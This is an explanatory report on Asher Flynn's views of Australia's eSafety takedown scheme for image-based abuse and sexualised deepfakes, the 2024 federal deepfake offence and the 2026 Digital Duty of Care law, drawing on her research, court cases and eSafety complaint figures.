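# Asher Flynn on platform regulation, the eSafety Commissioner and the Online Safety Act

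## Who is Asher Flynn, and how does Australia's takedown scheme work?

Asher Flynn is an Australian criminologist who studies how people use technology to harass, threaten and humiliate others. Much of her work concerns image-based sexual abuse, which means creating, sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of someone without consent. More recently she has studied sexualised deepfakes, which are images or videos altered or generated with AI to show a real person nude or in a sexual way. Australia deals with this abuse partly through a regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), which takes complaints from the people shown and can order individuals, platforms and websites to take the images down. Flynn's views on platform regulation are largely about this scheme and what Parliament should add to it.

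Flynn is a professor at Monash University in Melbourne and a chief investigator at the Australian Research Council's Centre for the Elimination of Violence Against Women, where she leads the work on technology-facilitated violence. Monash University's *A decade of digital harm*, a release announcing her inaugural professorial lecture in May 2026, says her national survey found that half of Australian adults report having experienced technology-facilitated abuse and a quarter report having committed it. Her research on sexualised deepfakes drew on interviews with perpetrators as well as victims.

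According to Monash Lens' *Asher Flynn*, a profile that predates her promotion to professor, she has advised eSafety, the United Nations, and two companies that eSafety regulates, Meta and the dating app Bumble. The profile also describes her as the only Australian member of Meta's Global Women's Safety Board. Her ties to both the regulator and the platforms do not point to one obvious bias, but they are worth knowing about when she praises eSafety or criticises a platform.

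### Where the scheme came from

The scheme goes back to a Senate inquiry into what was then called "revenge porn". In February 2016 the committee made eight recommendations, including that the federal government consider letting an agency issue takedown notices for intimate images shared without consent. The government took up the idea in a discussion paper, the Department of Communications and the Arts' *Civil penalties regime for non-consensual sharing of intimate images* (2017). The communications minister, Mitch Fifield (2017), launched the consultation that May, and submissions were open until 30 June. The department proposed a ban on sharing such images, civil penalties for breaking it, and a larger role for the Children's eSafety Commissioner, as the office was then called. (A civil penalty is a sum that a court orders someone to pay for breaking the law, without a criminal conviction.)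 The department did not seek views on existing criminal offences, which the new regime would operate alongside.

In a footnote to that paper, the department cited a submission that Nicola Henry, Anastasia Powell and Flynn had made to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry on privacy in September 2015. The citation supported the point that people share intimate images for reasons other than revenge, including sexual gratification, fun, notoriety and money. The department also used a survey by Powell and Henry of 3,000 adults, one in ten of whom reported that someone had posted or sent a nude or semi-nude picture of them without consent. No submission from Flynn to the 2017 consultation was found. According to her profile, her research has informed federal law, but the footnote is the only evidence found of its influence on this particular law.

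The government's main argument for a civil scheme was speed. When Mitch Fifield (2017) announced the bill on 6 December, he and the Minister for Women, Michaelia Cash, argued that victims mainly want the images removed, and that too many never pursue criminal charges because court is slow and expensive. Under a civil scheme, a victim could get an image removed without involving the police, and prosecution would remain possible. The ministers' claim about what victims want was plausible, but at this stage they gave no figures to support it.

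Australia's *Enhancing Online Safety (Non-consensual Sharing of Intimate Images) Act 2018* made anyone who posts or threatens to post an intimate image liable to a civil penalty and set up the complaints system. Connor and Trengove's *Regulating image-based abuse* describes eSafety as the first government agency to run a dedicated scheme for removing such images. The scheme moved to the Online Safety Act 2021 in January 2022. In its announcement, *Platforms and individuals face tougher rules over image-based abuse*, eSafety highlighted that the deadline for platforms would fall from 48 hours to 24 and said that the updated scheme would cover deepfakes.

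### What the law covers

The regulator calls the conduct image-based abuse, a term with a narrower legal scope than the researchers' term. eSafety's *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025) defines it as sharing an intimate image online, or threatening to, without the consent of the person shown. Creating an image is not enough, so someone who runs a colleague's photograph through a nudify app (a tool that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude) and keeps the result on his phone has not broken this part of the Act.

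An intimate image is a photo or video that shows, or appears to show, any of the following:

- a person's genital or anal area, bare or in underwear
- the breasts of a person who identifies as female, transgender or intersex
- private activity, such as undressing, showering or sex
- a person without religious or cultural attire that they normally wear in public

The image must also show the person in circumstances where an ordinary reasonable person would expect privacy, so a photo of a topless bather on a public beach would probably fall outside the definition.

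The words "appears to show" cover deepfakes, as well as a real nude photograph of a stranger tagged with someone else's name. Drawings and cartoons usually aren't covered. Fakes are covered because a convincing one can humiliate its target much as a real picture can, and people made this point to the government early. The 2017 discussion paper listed doctored images among the material that people share, and Noelle Martin (2017), in *Civil penalties regime for non-consensual sharing of intimate images*, drew on about five years as a target of altered-image abuse to suggest how the new regime could deal with it. The privacy test fits deepfakes a little awkwardly because no private moment took place, but eSafety reads the test broadly and names deepfakes in its guidance.

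The person shown in an image can complain or authorise someone else to do so. Parents and guardians can complain for a child under 16 or for a person who cannot manage their own affairs. Either the person shown or the person who posted the image must ordinarily live in Australia. A complainant does not have to know who posted the image or report it to the platform first. Consent counts only if it is express, voluntary and informed, and nobody under 18 can give it. A person who agreed to an image being online can later lodge an objection, and eSafety can also order removal on that basis.

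Section 75 of the Act bans posting, or threatening to post, an intimate image without consent. There are exemptions for police work, court proceedings, genuine medical or scientific purposes, and posts that an ordinary reasonable person would find acceptable. The ban on threats is limited in practice. eSafety warns that it will generally be unable to take regulatory action when an unknown blackmailer threatens to release a picture that is not yet online.

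### From informal request to court

In most cases, eSafety first asks the platform to remove the images, usually under the platform's own terms of service, because it finds that this gets them down faster than a formal order. It can skip this step when a provider has a record of ignoring requests.

| Tool | Who receives it | What it asks for | If the recipient does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Platform or website | Removal of the image | No penalty |
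| Service provider notification | Platform or website | Formal awareness of the image | No penalty, though eSafety can publicly name a service with repeated cases that breach its own terms |
| Removal notice | Poster, platform, website or hosting company | All reasonable steps to remove the image within 24 hours, or longer if eSafety allows | Up to 500 penalty units |
| Remedial direction | Poster | Specific steps, such as deleting the image from a device | Up to 500 penalty units |

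The platform's 24 hours start when eSafety gives the notice. The Act sets no deadline for eSafety to issue a notice, and the regulator ranks complaints by urgency, how accessible the image is and how vulnerable the person is.

eSafety's *Compliance and Enforcement Policy* (2024) describes what can follow when someone breaks the ban or ignores a notice. The mildest response is a formal warning. eSafety can also accept an enforceable undertaking, which is a promise that a court will enforce, or arrange an infringement notice, which works like a fine that the recipient can pay to avoid court. For one contravention the infringement amount is 12 penalty units for an individual and 60 for a company, and each further day of ignoring a deadline counts as a separate contravention. In urgent or serious cases eSafety can ask a court for an injunction. The largest sums require a civil penalty order,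 and only a court can make one.

Federal law sets fines in penalty units, whose dollar value rises over time. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026) gives the value as $364 from 1 July 2026. At that rate, the maximum penalty of 500 units is $182,000 for an individual. A court can order a company to pay five times as much, $910,000. In 2017 the ministers gave the equivalent figures as $105,000 and $525,000.

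The company figure is now out of date. Parliament passed an amending law on 25 November 2026 (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that the law's new powers are now in effect and that platforms face larger penalties for ignoring removal notices. The September exposure draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), gives some idea of the scale. It set 6,000 penalty units for disobeying the new kinds of notice it created, which is about $2.2 million at the current rate, or $10.9 million for a company under the usual rule that multiplies the penalty by five. The law's broader duty of care does not start for another year, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take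 down harmful content* (2026).

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a woman in Perth finds that an anonymous account has posted a sexualised deepfake of her on a large social platform. She also finds a copy on a website whose owner and servers are overseas.

She can complain directly to eSafety through its online form. Because she lives in Australia, her complaint is valid wherever the person who posted the image is. The scheme covers the image even though it is fake, because it appears to show her nude. She should supply web addresses, screenshots and usernames, because a removal notice must identify the image well enough for the recipient to find it.

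Getting the platform to act is the easier part. eSafety first asks it to remove the post, and a company with staff and business in Australia has good reason to agree. If it refuses, eSafety can give it a removal notice and start enforcement if the post is still up after 24 hours. The notice covers only the material it identifies, so if a second account uploads the picture next week, the woman pictured will probably have to go back to eSafety with the new address.

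To identify the person behind the account, eSafety can order the platform to hand over his contact details or other identifying information. The penalty for not complying is up to 100 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a company. But a platform can only hand over what it holds, and a disposable email address may not identify him. If eSafety identifies him, it can direct him to delete the image from his devices and can ask the court to penalise him. Any civil penalty goes to the government, not to her. She can report him to the police at the same time, and eSafety must itself refer sufficiently serious cases to them.

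The overseas website is harder to deal with, although the Act applies to it. The Department of Infrastructure's *Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2024), an issues paper for the independent review, explains that the law covers most websites to the extent that people in Australia can reach them. eSafety can therefore send removal notices to the site's owner and to the company that hosts it. The notice to the host may work better, since a large hosting company has more to lose than an anonymous site owner. If both ignore the notices, eSafety can still go to court, but a penalty order has little effect on a business with no money, staff or customers it cares about in Australia.

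eSafety also cannot have the page blocked. Its long-standing power to make internet providers block material applies to depictions of extreme violence, such as terrorist acts. The blocking notices in the 2026 law are aimed at apps and websites predominantly designed or used to generate fake nudes, not at sites that only display her picture. If she learns which nudify app the poster used, eSafety may be able to act against the app, but that will not remove the existing image.

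The 2026 changes may give her a way to make the page harder to find. Until then, eSafety could order search engines to drop links only to the worst categories of illegal material, such as child sexual abuse material. The September draft extended this power to intimate images, again with a 24-hour deadline, provided eSafety had first issued a removal notice for the image. This provision was still in the bill when the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee issued its report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), in November. If eSafety orders search engines to drop the link, a search for her name should no longer lead to the page, but anyone who has the address can still open it.

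## Does Flynn think takedown and criminal law serve victims well?

Flynn thinks well of Australia's takedown scheme and less well of its criminal law. She set out both views in *Legal loopholes don't help victims of sexualised deepfakes abuse*, an April 2024 Monash Lens article written with Anastasia Powell, Asia Eaton and Adrian Scott. They praised eSafety's reporting portal and its power to compel the removal of sexualised deepfakes. A year later, in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, the same team counted that power among Australia's "globally advanced responses" and gave it as a reason for doing their research there. In both pieces they praised the powers Parliament gave eSafety, but did not measure how often or how quickly images come down.

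The article was more critical of the criminal law. According to the authors, every state and territory except Tasmania already made it a crime to share, or threaten to share, a sexualised deepfake of an adult. Only Victoria's law specifically covered making one. Elsewhere it was unclear whether someone who made or kept such an image had committed any crime.

### Flynn's evidence on the 2024 deepfake bill

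In June 2024 the federal government introduced the Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Bill. The existing federal offence covered only "private sexual material", so the person shown had to have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Federal prosecutors told a Senate committee that if someone pasted a woman's face onto a publicly available pornographic video, the offence generally wouldn't cover the result, because nobody expects privacy for an ordinary picture of their face.

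*Key Issues*, the main chapter of the Australian parliamentary committee's report, describes how the bill dropped the privacy test and relied on consent. Sending sexual material of an adult by phone or internet would be a crime if the sender knew that the person shown did not consent, or was reckless about whether they did. The maximum sentence would be six years in prison, or seven if the sender had also created or altered the material or already had three civil penalty orders against them under the Online Safety Act 2021.

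Flynn gave evidence to the committee on 23 July 2024. She approved of the recklessness rule, under which a person who gives no thought to consent can still be guilty. But the bill did not define consent, and she wanted a clear definition so that offenders could not argue that the law did not cover their situation. The Attorney-General's Department replied that the word would have its ordinary meaning of free and voluntary agreement, and that the Law Reform Commission was already examining the subject.

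She also told the committee that perpetrators often threaten to create or distribute an image, whether or not one exists. The bill did not make such threats an offence, but prosecutors said that an existing offence of using a phone or internet service to menace or harass someone could cover threats sent that way. Threats made in person were outside federal law.

Her third point was about young offenders. The bill protected only adults, but a child as young as ten could commit the offence, for example by making and sharing a fake of a teacher. Because the penalties were so heavy, Flynn thought the Director of Public Prosecutions should approve any charge against a child, and she wanted more emphasis on education. According to the transcript, she favoured requiring approval "from 16 and above" and said this was working well in Victoria. Victoria's rule applies to children under 16, so she may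 have misspoken. The Australian Federal Police said it had never charged anyone under 18 with the existing offence.

Other witnesses thought the bill was too harsh. The Law Council of Australia pointed out that comparable state offences carried maximum sentences of around three years. The New South Wales Council for Civil Liberties and Scarlet Alliance, which represents sex workers, called the penalties excessive and the approach reactive. Flynn told LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, that six years was "quite a significant penalty" compared with those for other offences she had studied, and she welcomed the message it sent. The committee supported the bill, and Parliament passed it later that year.

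### Should making a deepfake be a crime in itself?

Flynn told LSJ that she found it "disappointing" that the bill did not make creating a sexualised deepfake without consent a crime in itself.

Many witnesses agreed with her. The British legal scholar Clare McGlynn and her co-author Rüya Tuna Toparlak compared making a deepfake to voyeurism, which many countries punish even when the victim never finds out and the offender never meant to share anything. Flynn and her co-authors also argued that a ban on making these images would make it harder to advertise nudify apps.

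The government's answer was based on the constitution, which lets the federal Parliament make laws only on certain subjects. The Attorney-General's Department said that the states and territories normally deal with the "pure creation" of sexual material. Some lawyers at the inquiry thought this too cautious. Michael Bradley and Vinny Vijay argued that making an image with AI requires a phone or internet service, which federal law can regulate. That argument works for a nudify website but less well for someone who runs the software on his own computer. Jonathan Clough, a law professor, suggested relying on Australia's international obligations, or making it an offence to access the material.

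The committee left the question to the states, recommending that the federal Attorney-General keep working with the state and territory attorneys-general on matching creation offences and on offences for threats made in person. It therefore accepted Flynn's point that creation itself does serious harm, but not that this bill had to deal with it. Victoria was the only jurisdiction with a creation offence when Flynn spoke to LSJ in mid-2024, though that may well have changed since.

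The first conviction under the federal law depended on the images having been shared. William Yeates, an Adelaide law student, altered a teenager's school graduation photo and other pictures from her social media account, and posted the results on X and a pornographic site. The Queenslander's *‘I will heal’: deepfake porn survivor’s courageous vow* (2026) reports that he committed the offences between October 2024 and February 2025, aged 18, and pleaded guilty in April 2026. The charges were for creating or altering the material, but this is the aggravated form of the sharing offence, so it would not have applied if he had kept the images on his laptop.

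On 27 October 2026 the judge sentenced him to two years and three months in prison but suspended the whole term, according to The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026). The prosecutor had asked for some time in custody. The judge took into account his youth, guilty plea, remorse and mental health diagnoses, and ordered him to pay the victim's medical expenses. The judge noted that the victim still fears the images will resurface. A conviction cannot prevent that, which is one reason victims also need a way to get images removed.

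### What Flynn's own research found

Two studies inform Flynn's view of how the law works for victims. The first is a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which she and her colleagues published in *The British Journal of Criminology* in 2022. In the survey, 14.1% said someone had created, distributed or threatened to distribute a digitally altered image showing them in a sexualised way. About 8% said they had done this to someone else, and men and younger people were more likely to say so. eSafety (2024) gives the respondents' age range as 16 to 64, but Flynn's April 2024 article gives it as 16 to 84.

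The 14.1% figure covers altered images in general, which could include crude Photoshop work, so it is not the share of people targeted by AI deepfakes. The survey also took place before nudify apps became widespread. eSafety also cites a later survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, which included a question specifically about "deepfake pornography" videos. In that survey, 3.7% of Australian respondents reported having been a victim. The two figures don't conflict, because the later question was much narrower.

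For the second study, Flynn and colleagues interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims across Australia in June 2024. The interviews took place over Zoom audio and lasted 48 minutes on average. A recruitment company invited people on its database, 33 said they were eligible, and 25 took part for a small payment. Eight of the perpetrators were men, and 11 of the victims were women.

All ten perpetrators had made and shared images. Some wanted revenge on a former partner, and others wanted to impress or amuse their friends. Several were curious about what the software could do. Perpetrators often played down what they had done, for example as a joke or "art". Four victims described sextortion, which is blackmail by threatening to share sexual images.

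No perpetrator in the study had faced a legal penalty, and only one mentioned a victim threatening to go to the police. Three victims tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action. The police advised one, who had reported twice, to change their phone number, and told another to delete the photo. Other victims were too embarrassed to report or assumed the police would not care. In a Monash University release about the study, *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, Flynn argued that minimising the abuse makes it harder to recognise and report, which weakens accountability and deterrence.

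Interviews like these are good evidence of how the abuse happens and how people excuse it. They cannot show what proportion of cases end in prosecution, and the authors say the sample does not represent Australia. Someone facing charges would probably be reluctant to talk to a researcher about it, so the sample may have missed the people the police had caught. The interviews also took place before the new federal law.

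They also support Flynn's case for a creation offence less than one might expect. All ten perpetrators had shared the images, and by her own account sharing was already a crime in nearly all of Australia. Most seem to have avoided legal consequences because nobody reported them, and when victims in the study did go to the police, nothing was done. A creation offence alone would not fix either problem. It would matter more for people who make images without sharing them, but their victims may never find out and so are unlikely to appear in a study like this.

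We also learn little about eSafety from the interviews. All the failed attempts to get help that the paper describes involved the police, and it includes no account of a complaint to eSafety. A victim the police turned away might still have got the image removed. To judge the takedown scheme, we need eSafety's own records.

### How well does the takedown scheme work?

eSafety (2026) released yearly figures for the scheme in response to a freedom of information request. In the table below, the removal notices column combines notices to posters, platforms and hosting companies.

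| Financial year | Complaints | Valid complaints that met the legal threshold | Informal notifications | Removal notices | Remedial directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 4,589 | 3,641 | 3,478 | 2 | 4 |
| 2022–23 | 9,765 | 8,415 | 4,547 | 15 | 5 |
| 2023–24 | 7,570 | 5,785 | 863 | 4 | 3 |
| 2024–25 | 6,279 | 4,636 | 775 | 1 | 1 |
| 2025–26 (to 31 December) | 3,930 | 2,762 | 574 | 0 | 1 |
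| Total | 32,133 | 25,239 | 10,237 | 22 | 14 |

eSafety hardly ever uses the power that Flynn and her co-authors praise. It issued 22 removal notices in this period, fewer than one for every thousand complaints that met the threshold. Its explanation, in evidence to the 2024 Senate inquiry, was that informal action had worked in over 80% of instances, so formal notices were rarely necessary. This is plausible, though a platform may cooperate partly because it knows that a formal notice could follow.

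If informal action failed in just under a fifth of cases, more than 1,700 notifications would have been unsuccessful by mid-2024, yet eSafety had issued only 21 removal notices by then. Many of the failures may have involved anonymous overseas sites that would have ignored a formal notice too. If so, the small number of notices reflects the scheme's limits as well as its success.

eSafety has since given higher figures. In eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*, it said that it had removed over 85% of image-based abuse material in the previous financial year, and more recently eSafety has claimed a 98% success rate in getting intimate content taken down. The improvement may be real, but the first figure was a share of informal actions and the second a share of material, so they do not form a clear trend. A high removal rate also doesn't mean that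 eSafety removed something for nearly everyone who complained. In 2024–25 it sent 775 informal notifications, against 4,636 complaints that met the threshold.

Sextortion probably explains much of this difference, because eSafety can do little about an image that isn't online yet. According to eSafety, threats to share images made up about 55% of all reports in the nine months to March 2024, and sextortion about three-quarters of reports from adults. Most of the people reporting were boys and men. eSafety's *Swipe right for sextortion* (2026) counts more than 3,300 sextortion reports in 2025, 86% of them from males. The typical complainant is therefore quite different from the victim people usually have in mind, a woman shown in a posted deepfake, and the complaint totals are weak evidence of how well the scheme serves her.

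The informal route also has a weaker legal basis than the formal one. In *FOI 25278 Document created under section 17 of the FOI Act* (2026), eSafety explains that it now calls these messages "complaint notifications" instead of "informal requests", to make clear that they inform platforms about content and do not direct them to act. eSafety changed its procedures for both informal notifications and removal notices after a tribunal ruled in the Baumgarten matter in February 2025. According to eSafety, when the case later reached a court, one judge was inclined to think that eSafety can make requests without immediate legal consequences, but the others did not decide the point. In the second half of 2025, eSafety also sent its first eight service provider notifications about intimate images. These notifications have a clear basis in the Act.

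### The Rotondo case

The best-known test of the scheme's court powers is eSafety's case against Anthony Rotondo, who posted deepfakes of several high-profile Australian women on the website MrDeepFakes. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning deepfake image-based abuse on online platforms*, eSafety went to court on 20 October 2023 to seek removal of the images and an injunction. Rotondo broke a court order to stop publishing them, and later that year the court fined him $25,000 for contempt. On 26 September 2025, almost two years after the case began, the Federal Court ordered him to pay a civil penalty of $343,500 plus costs.

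McGlynn gave expert evidence in the case on the psychological and reputational harm that deepfakes cause. She explains in *Prof McGlynn’s Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia* that she also stressed the need for legal responses beyond criminal law.

The criminal case took even longer. Rotondo had been living in the Philippines, and Queensland police arrested him in October 2023 after he travelled to the Gold Coast. A jury found him guilty of 17 offences: 11 of stalking, five of distributing intimate images and one of distributing child exploitation material. His targets included current and former students of a Brisbane private school. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) reports that he was sentenced in September 2026 to two years, which he had already served awaiting trial. According to the article, he remained in custody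 on other charges.

The penalty is large enough to worry an ordinary person who might do the same. It did much less to stop Rotondo quickly, since he defied a court order and was overseas for much of the time. The police union had warned the 2024 inquiry that civil penalties also have little effect on an offender with a low income and few assets. The case supports Flynn's view that Australia needs both civil and criminal law, though neither gave the women a quick result.

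### A harsher view of eSafety

Noelle Martin, who made a submission on the planned scheme in 2017, is much more critical of eSafety than Flynn is. In a case study of the regulator's setup, operations and responses to deepfake abuse, Martin asks whether it makes Australians safer online. She finds "significant problems" with its approach of waiting for complaints and removing material, and argues that governments should reconsider this approach before copying Australia. To show the size of the industry behind the images, she notes that the largest deepfake abuse sites have had billions of views, that Google sends them traffic, and that Visa and Mastercard have helped people pay for the material.

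The figures partly support this argument. eSafety sent fewer than 800 informal notifications about intimate images in 2024–25, and a nudify app can produce that many fakes very quickly. Victims also can't complain until they find out about the images, and by then other people may have seen or saved them. In 2024 the Australian Human Rights Commission similarly called eSafety's removal powers crucial but said they come too late to deter people as more proactive measures might.

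Martin and Flynn disagree less than it first appears. Flynn praises eSafety's legal powers, but her research does not test how well the regulator uses them. She also argues that takedown and criminal law are not enough without duties on the companies that make and promote the tools. eSafety's removal rates, though hard to compare, favour Flynn on whether it helps people who complain about a posted image. Martin has the better case on prevention, because removing images one at a time does little to stop people making more of them.

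## What does Flynn want required of platforms, search engines and tool makers?

Flynn wants Australia to regulate the companies that make, host and advertise deepfake tools, as well as the people who use them. Her most specific proposals are in the 2025 interview paper, where Flynn and colleagues suggest four measures:

- Platforms and websites would have to remove apps and other tools that promote or facilitate the abuse.
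- Governments would restrict advertising for these tools.
- Search engines would show warnings about the harm when someone types in certain keywords.
- Pornography sites would take some responsibility for screening for deepfakes.

These are suggestions in a few paragraphs near the end of the paper, and the authors don't say who would enforce them. The authors also want countries to cooperate on regulating the tools.

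The list does not include safety by design, the practice of building protections into a product before release. The authors come closest when they argue that developers and hosts should be "answerable to community standards". In the May 2026 release from Monash University, Flynn called for tighter regulation of emerging AI tools and for digital safety to be built into workplaces and education. She also argued for looking beyond individual platforms to the attitudes that allow the abuse.

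The case for removing apps and restricting advertising is that the tools are too easy to find. Anyone can get one through a search engine or an app store without going near the dark web, and the authors think this makes using one seem normal. In their April 2024 article they pointed to advertisements on Instagram and X, and to a Google search for "free deepnude apps" that returned about 712,000 results. (That number says little about how many tools exist, since many of the results could be news stories or duplicates.)

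People in the study described pornography sites as an obvious place to share deepfakes. Flynn and colleagues argue that if a site claims to host only consensual adult content, a deepfake made without consent already breaks its rules.

### Does easy access create new offenders?

Most of these proposals depend on Flynn and colleagues' argument that commercial AI tools, social acceptance and a perceived lack of punishment have led people to commit this abuse when they otherwise might not have.

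The interviews show how little effort it takes. One man searched Google, found a website and put a picture in. Another was surprised at how simple it was and found it "quite scary". Perpetrators aged 35 and over often said they were curious about technology that had not existed when they were young.

But the study is weak evidence that easy access creates new offenders. Seven of the ten perpetrators had also committed image-based sexual abuse with real pictures. We don't know which came first, but for most of the group, AI may have been a new way to do something they were already willing to do. Few acted out of curiosity alone. The study also had no comparison group of people who were tempted but could not find a tool.

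Relying on what the perpetrators said about ease is also a problem, because the authors treat blaming the technology as one way perpetrators avoided responsibility. If "the app made it easy" is partly an excuse, it can't be strong evidence that the app caused the abuse.

Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, told the 2024 Senate inquiry that there were thousands of open-source AI apps, often free and usable by anyone with a smartphone, according to the Parliament of Australia. She also said explicit deepfakes had increased by as much as 550% "year on year" since 2019. That figure, which counts deepfakes rather than the people making them, probably describes the whole period, because growth at that rate every year would multiply the number more than a thousandfold in four years.

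The claim is still plausible, and the authors write only that limiting availability and advertising "may help". The effect probably depends on the perpetrator's motive. A few extra obstacles might deter those who, as Flynn told the same inquiry, think they are just having a laugh. They would probably do less to stop someone like the man in her study who circulated fakes of a former partner among their workmates, using software that a friend paid for.

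A better test would measure the abuse before and after popular tools disappear. Australia had a chance to do this in late 2025.

### What eSafety could do before the new law

That year, eSafety took action against three widely used nudify services that people had used to make child sexual exploitation material in schools. All three withdrew from Australia. According to eSafety (2026), they have since relaunched under a new owner with extra safety measures, including mandatory age checks.

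In May 2026 the provider of another large service had not responded to earlier contact from eSafety, so eSafety issued a formal direction and gave it 14 days to comply. eSafety did not name the service, to avoid promoting it. If the provider did not comply, eSafety could seek penalties of up to $49.5 million and order search engines to stop listing the site.

Before the 2026 law, eSafety regulated how such services operate mainly through industry codes and standards, which are enforceable rules for different parts of the online industry. Industry bodies draft the codes and eSafety registers them, but eSafety can write a standard itself where a code falls short. As eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* explains, one set covers the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terror content. A newer set limits children's access to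 age-restricted material.

The 2025 withdrawals show that eSafety can put pressure on a nudify business even when its only product is fake nudes. But the rules are mainly about children, while Flynn's proposals would protect adults too. Age checks may stop a 14-year-old from making a fake of a classmate, but they don't protect a woman from an adult colleague who uses the same service. A provider that kept children out and refused to process pictures of them could probably satisfy much of this regime while still making fake nudes of adults.

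The duty of care will replace both the codes and the government's non-binding safety expectations for online services, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's guide to the September draft of the new law. Under the draft, the codes stay in force until the duty begins.

### The digital duty of care

A digital duty of care requires online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, whereas the takedown scheme mostly responds to complaints. Delia Rickard, a former official at the consumer regulator, made the duty one of the main proposals of the independent statutory review of the Online Safety Act 2021. The Nightly's *Deepfake abuse app ban* describes the government's plan to legislate the duty alongside action on abusive apps.

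The review's report came out in February 2025. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* lists the recommendations the government considered implementing. They include a single duty based on safety by design and risk assessment, public reporting by high-risk services, audits, and new notices for removing nudify apps and websites. The government released its response to the review on 14 April 2026. In May it published an issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026), which included pornography sites, image generators, hosting companies, search engines and app stores among the services covered.

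The September draft from the Department of Infrastructure shows how the duty was meant to work. Whoever provides a service, or controls it from day to day, must ensure a "safe online environment" so far as is reasonably practicable. This means weighing several things:

- how likely the harm is and how serious it would be
- what the company knows, or ought to know, about the risk and ways to reduce it
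- whether suitable ways to reduce it are available
- whether their cost, or their effect on privacy, would be grossly disproportionate to the risk

The company must also assess its risks in writing at least once a year, and again before any change that could create new ones. It must keep each assessment for six years and give it to eSafety within 30 days if asked. The draft set the maximum penalty for breaching the duty at 60,000 penalty units, or about $109 million for a company at the current rate.

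By mid-October the communications minister, Anika Wells, had reduced her own powers under the bill, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister's powers* (2026). To get the bill through the Senate, the government agreed with the Greens to raise the maximum penalty to 5% of a company's global revenue. Parliament passed it on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk of multibillion-dollar fines* (2026).

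According to So, the law also aims to let people sue social media companies whose design or operation harms them. That could matter to victims, because civil penalties under the existing scheme go to the government. Low-risk small businesses are exempt.

The powers over nudify apps are already in effect, but the duty does not start until late 2027. It may not last long, because the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election.

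### How well does the new law match Flynn's proposals?

Flynn does not appear to have made a submission to the statutory review or endorsed the duty of care by name, so the comparison here is this report's own. It relies on the September draft for details that Parliament may have changed.

The draft most closely matches Flynn's proposals on removing nudify apps. It would let eSafety order an app store to remove an app, or a search engine to remove links to it, within 24 hours. The Act also provides for blocking notices. Each order or notice applies to one app or website, although headlines called the plan a ban. The draft provisions on fake nude material do not make it an offence to build or run a nudify app.

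eSafety must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the tool's main purpose or main use is generating fake nudes. A general chatbot that makes images, such as xAI's Grok, would probably fall outside this test even if thousands of people used it to undress photographs, because most people use it for other things. eSafety would have to rely on the duty of care or other powers instead. The draft duty does cover services that let users generate material with AI and share it online.

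**Restricting advertising.** The new notices only partly address this. They can require the removal of advertising, but in the draft they go only to app stores and search engines, not to Instagram and X, where the advertisements Flynn and her co-authors complained about appeared.

The duty of care would apply to those platforms, and the draft's list of serious harms includes material that promotes a criminal offence. An advertisement offering to undress someone in a photograph may not clearly promote an offence in a state where making the image is legal and only sharing it is a crime. This gives some support to Flynn's argument that criminalising the creation of these images would make the apps harder to advertise.

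**Warnings on searches.** The draft's notices require search engines to remove links, but not to add warnings. A search engine might choose to add warnings as a safeguard after assessing its risks. Removal is the stronger measure for nudify apps that eSafety knows about, though warnings could still help with new apps it has not found yet.

**Screening by pornography sites.** The duty covers pornography sites, but it is unclear how much it would require them to do about deepfakes of adults. The draft's list of serious harms does not explicitly include intimate images shared without consent. The nearest item is material "intended to cause serious harm" by menacing or harassing someone.

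That wording fits a man taking revenge on his former partner better than it fits many of the people Flynn interviewed, who said they wanted to amuse their friends or show off their skills. Their victims may suffer just as much, but a site could argue that the person who posted the image did not intend serious harm. The draft let the minister add harms to the list, which would be one way to fix this if that power survived the October changes. A better solution would be to name these images in the law and make consent the test, as the federal criminal offence already does.

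### Objections to regulating platforms and tools

Critics most often say the duty is vague. The US ambassador, David Brat, argued that "vaguely defined" harms and very large penalties would push platforms to censor lawful speech. In *Comments to Australia's Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Johnson and Ambrose (2026) also objected to definitions they considered too broad. They warned that the bill's enforcement powers threatened encryption and that a right to sue would lead to frivolous lawsuits.

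They have a point about parts of the draft, such as the rule that services would have to protect children from material that encourages "hostile attitudes" towards women or gender equality. Flynn's proposals are much narrower. A company can tell fairly easily whether it is selling or advertising an app whose purpose is to undress people. The "reasonably practicable" test is also familiar, because Australian employers already work under a very similar one in workplace safety law.

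The encryption objection is harder to answer. In Flynn's study, perpetrators most commonly sent images by direct message, including to WhatsApp groups, one with up to 50 members. Screening pornography sites would not have caught those images, and an end-to-end encrypted service can't read them without weakening everyone else's privacy. This is a good reason to focus on the tools, since removing a nudify app doesn't require reading anyone's messages.

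Screening could also harm sex workers. If a pornography site faces a huge penalty for missing a deepfake and loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful video, it has good reason to delete any video it is unsure about. Performers would lose income, and strict identity checks could expose those who work under another name. Flynn and colleagues do not explain how a site should tell a deepfake from a consensual video.

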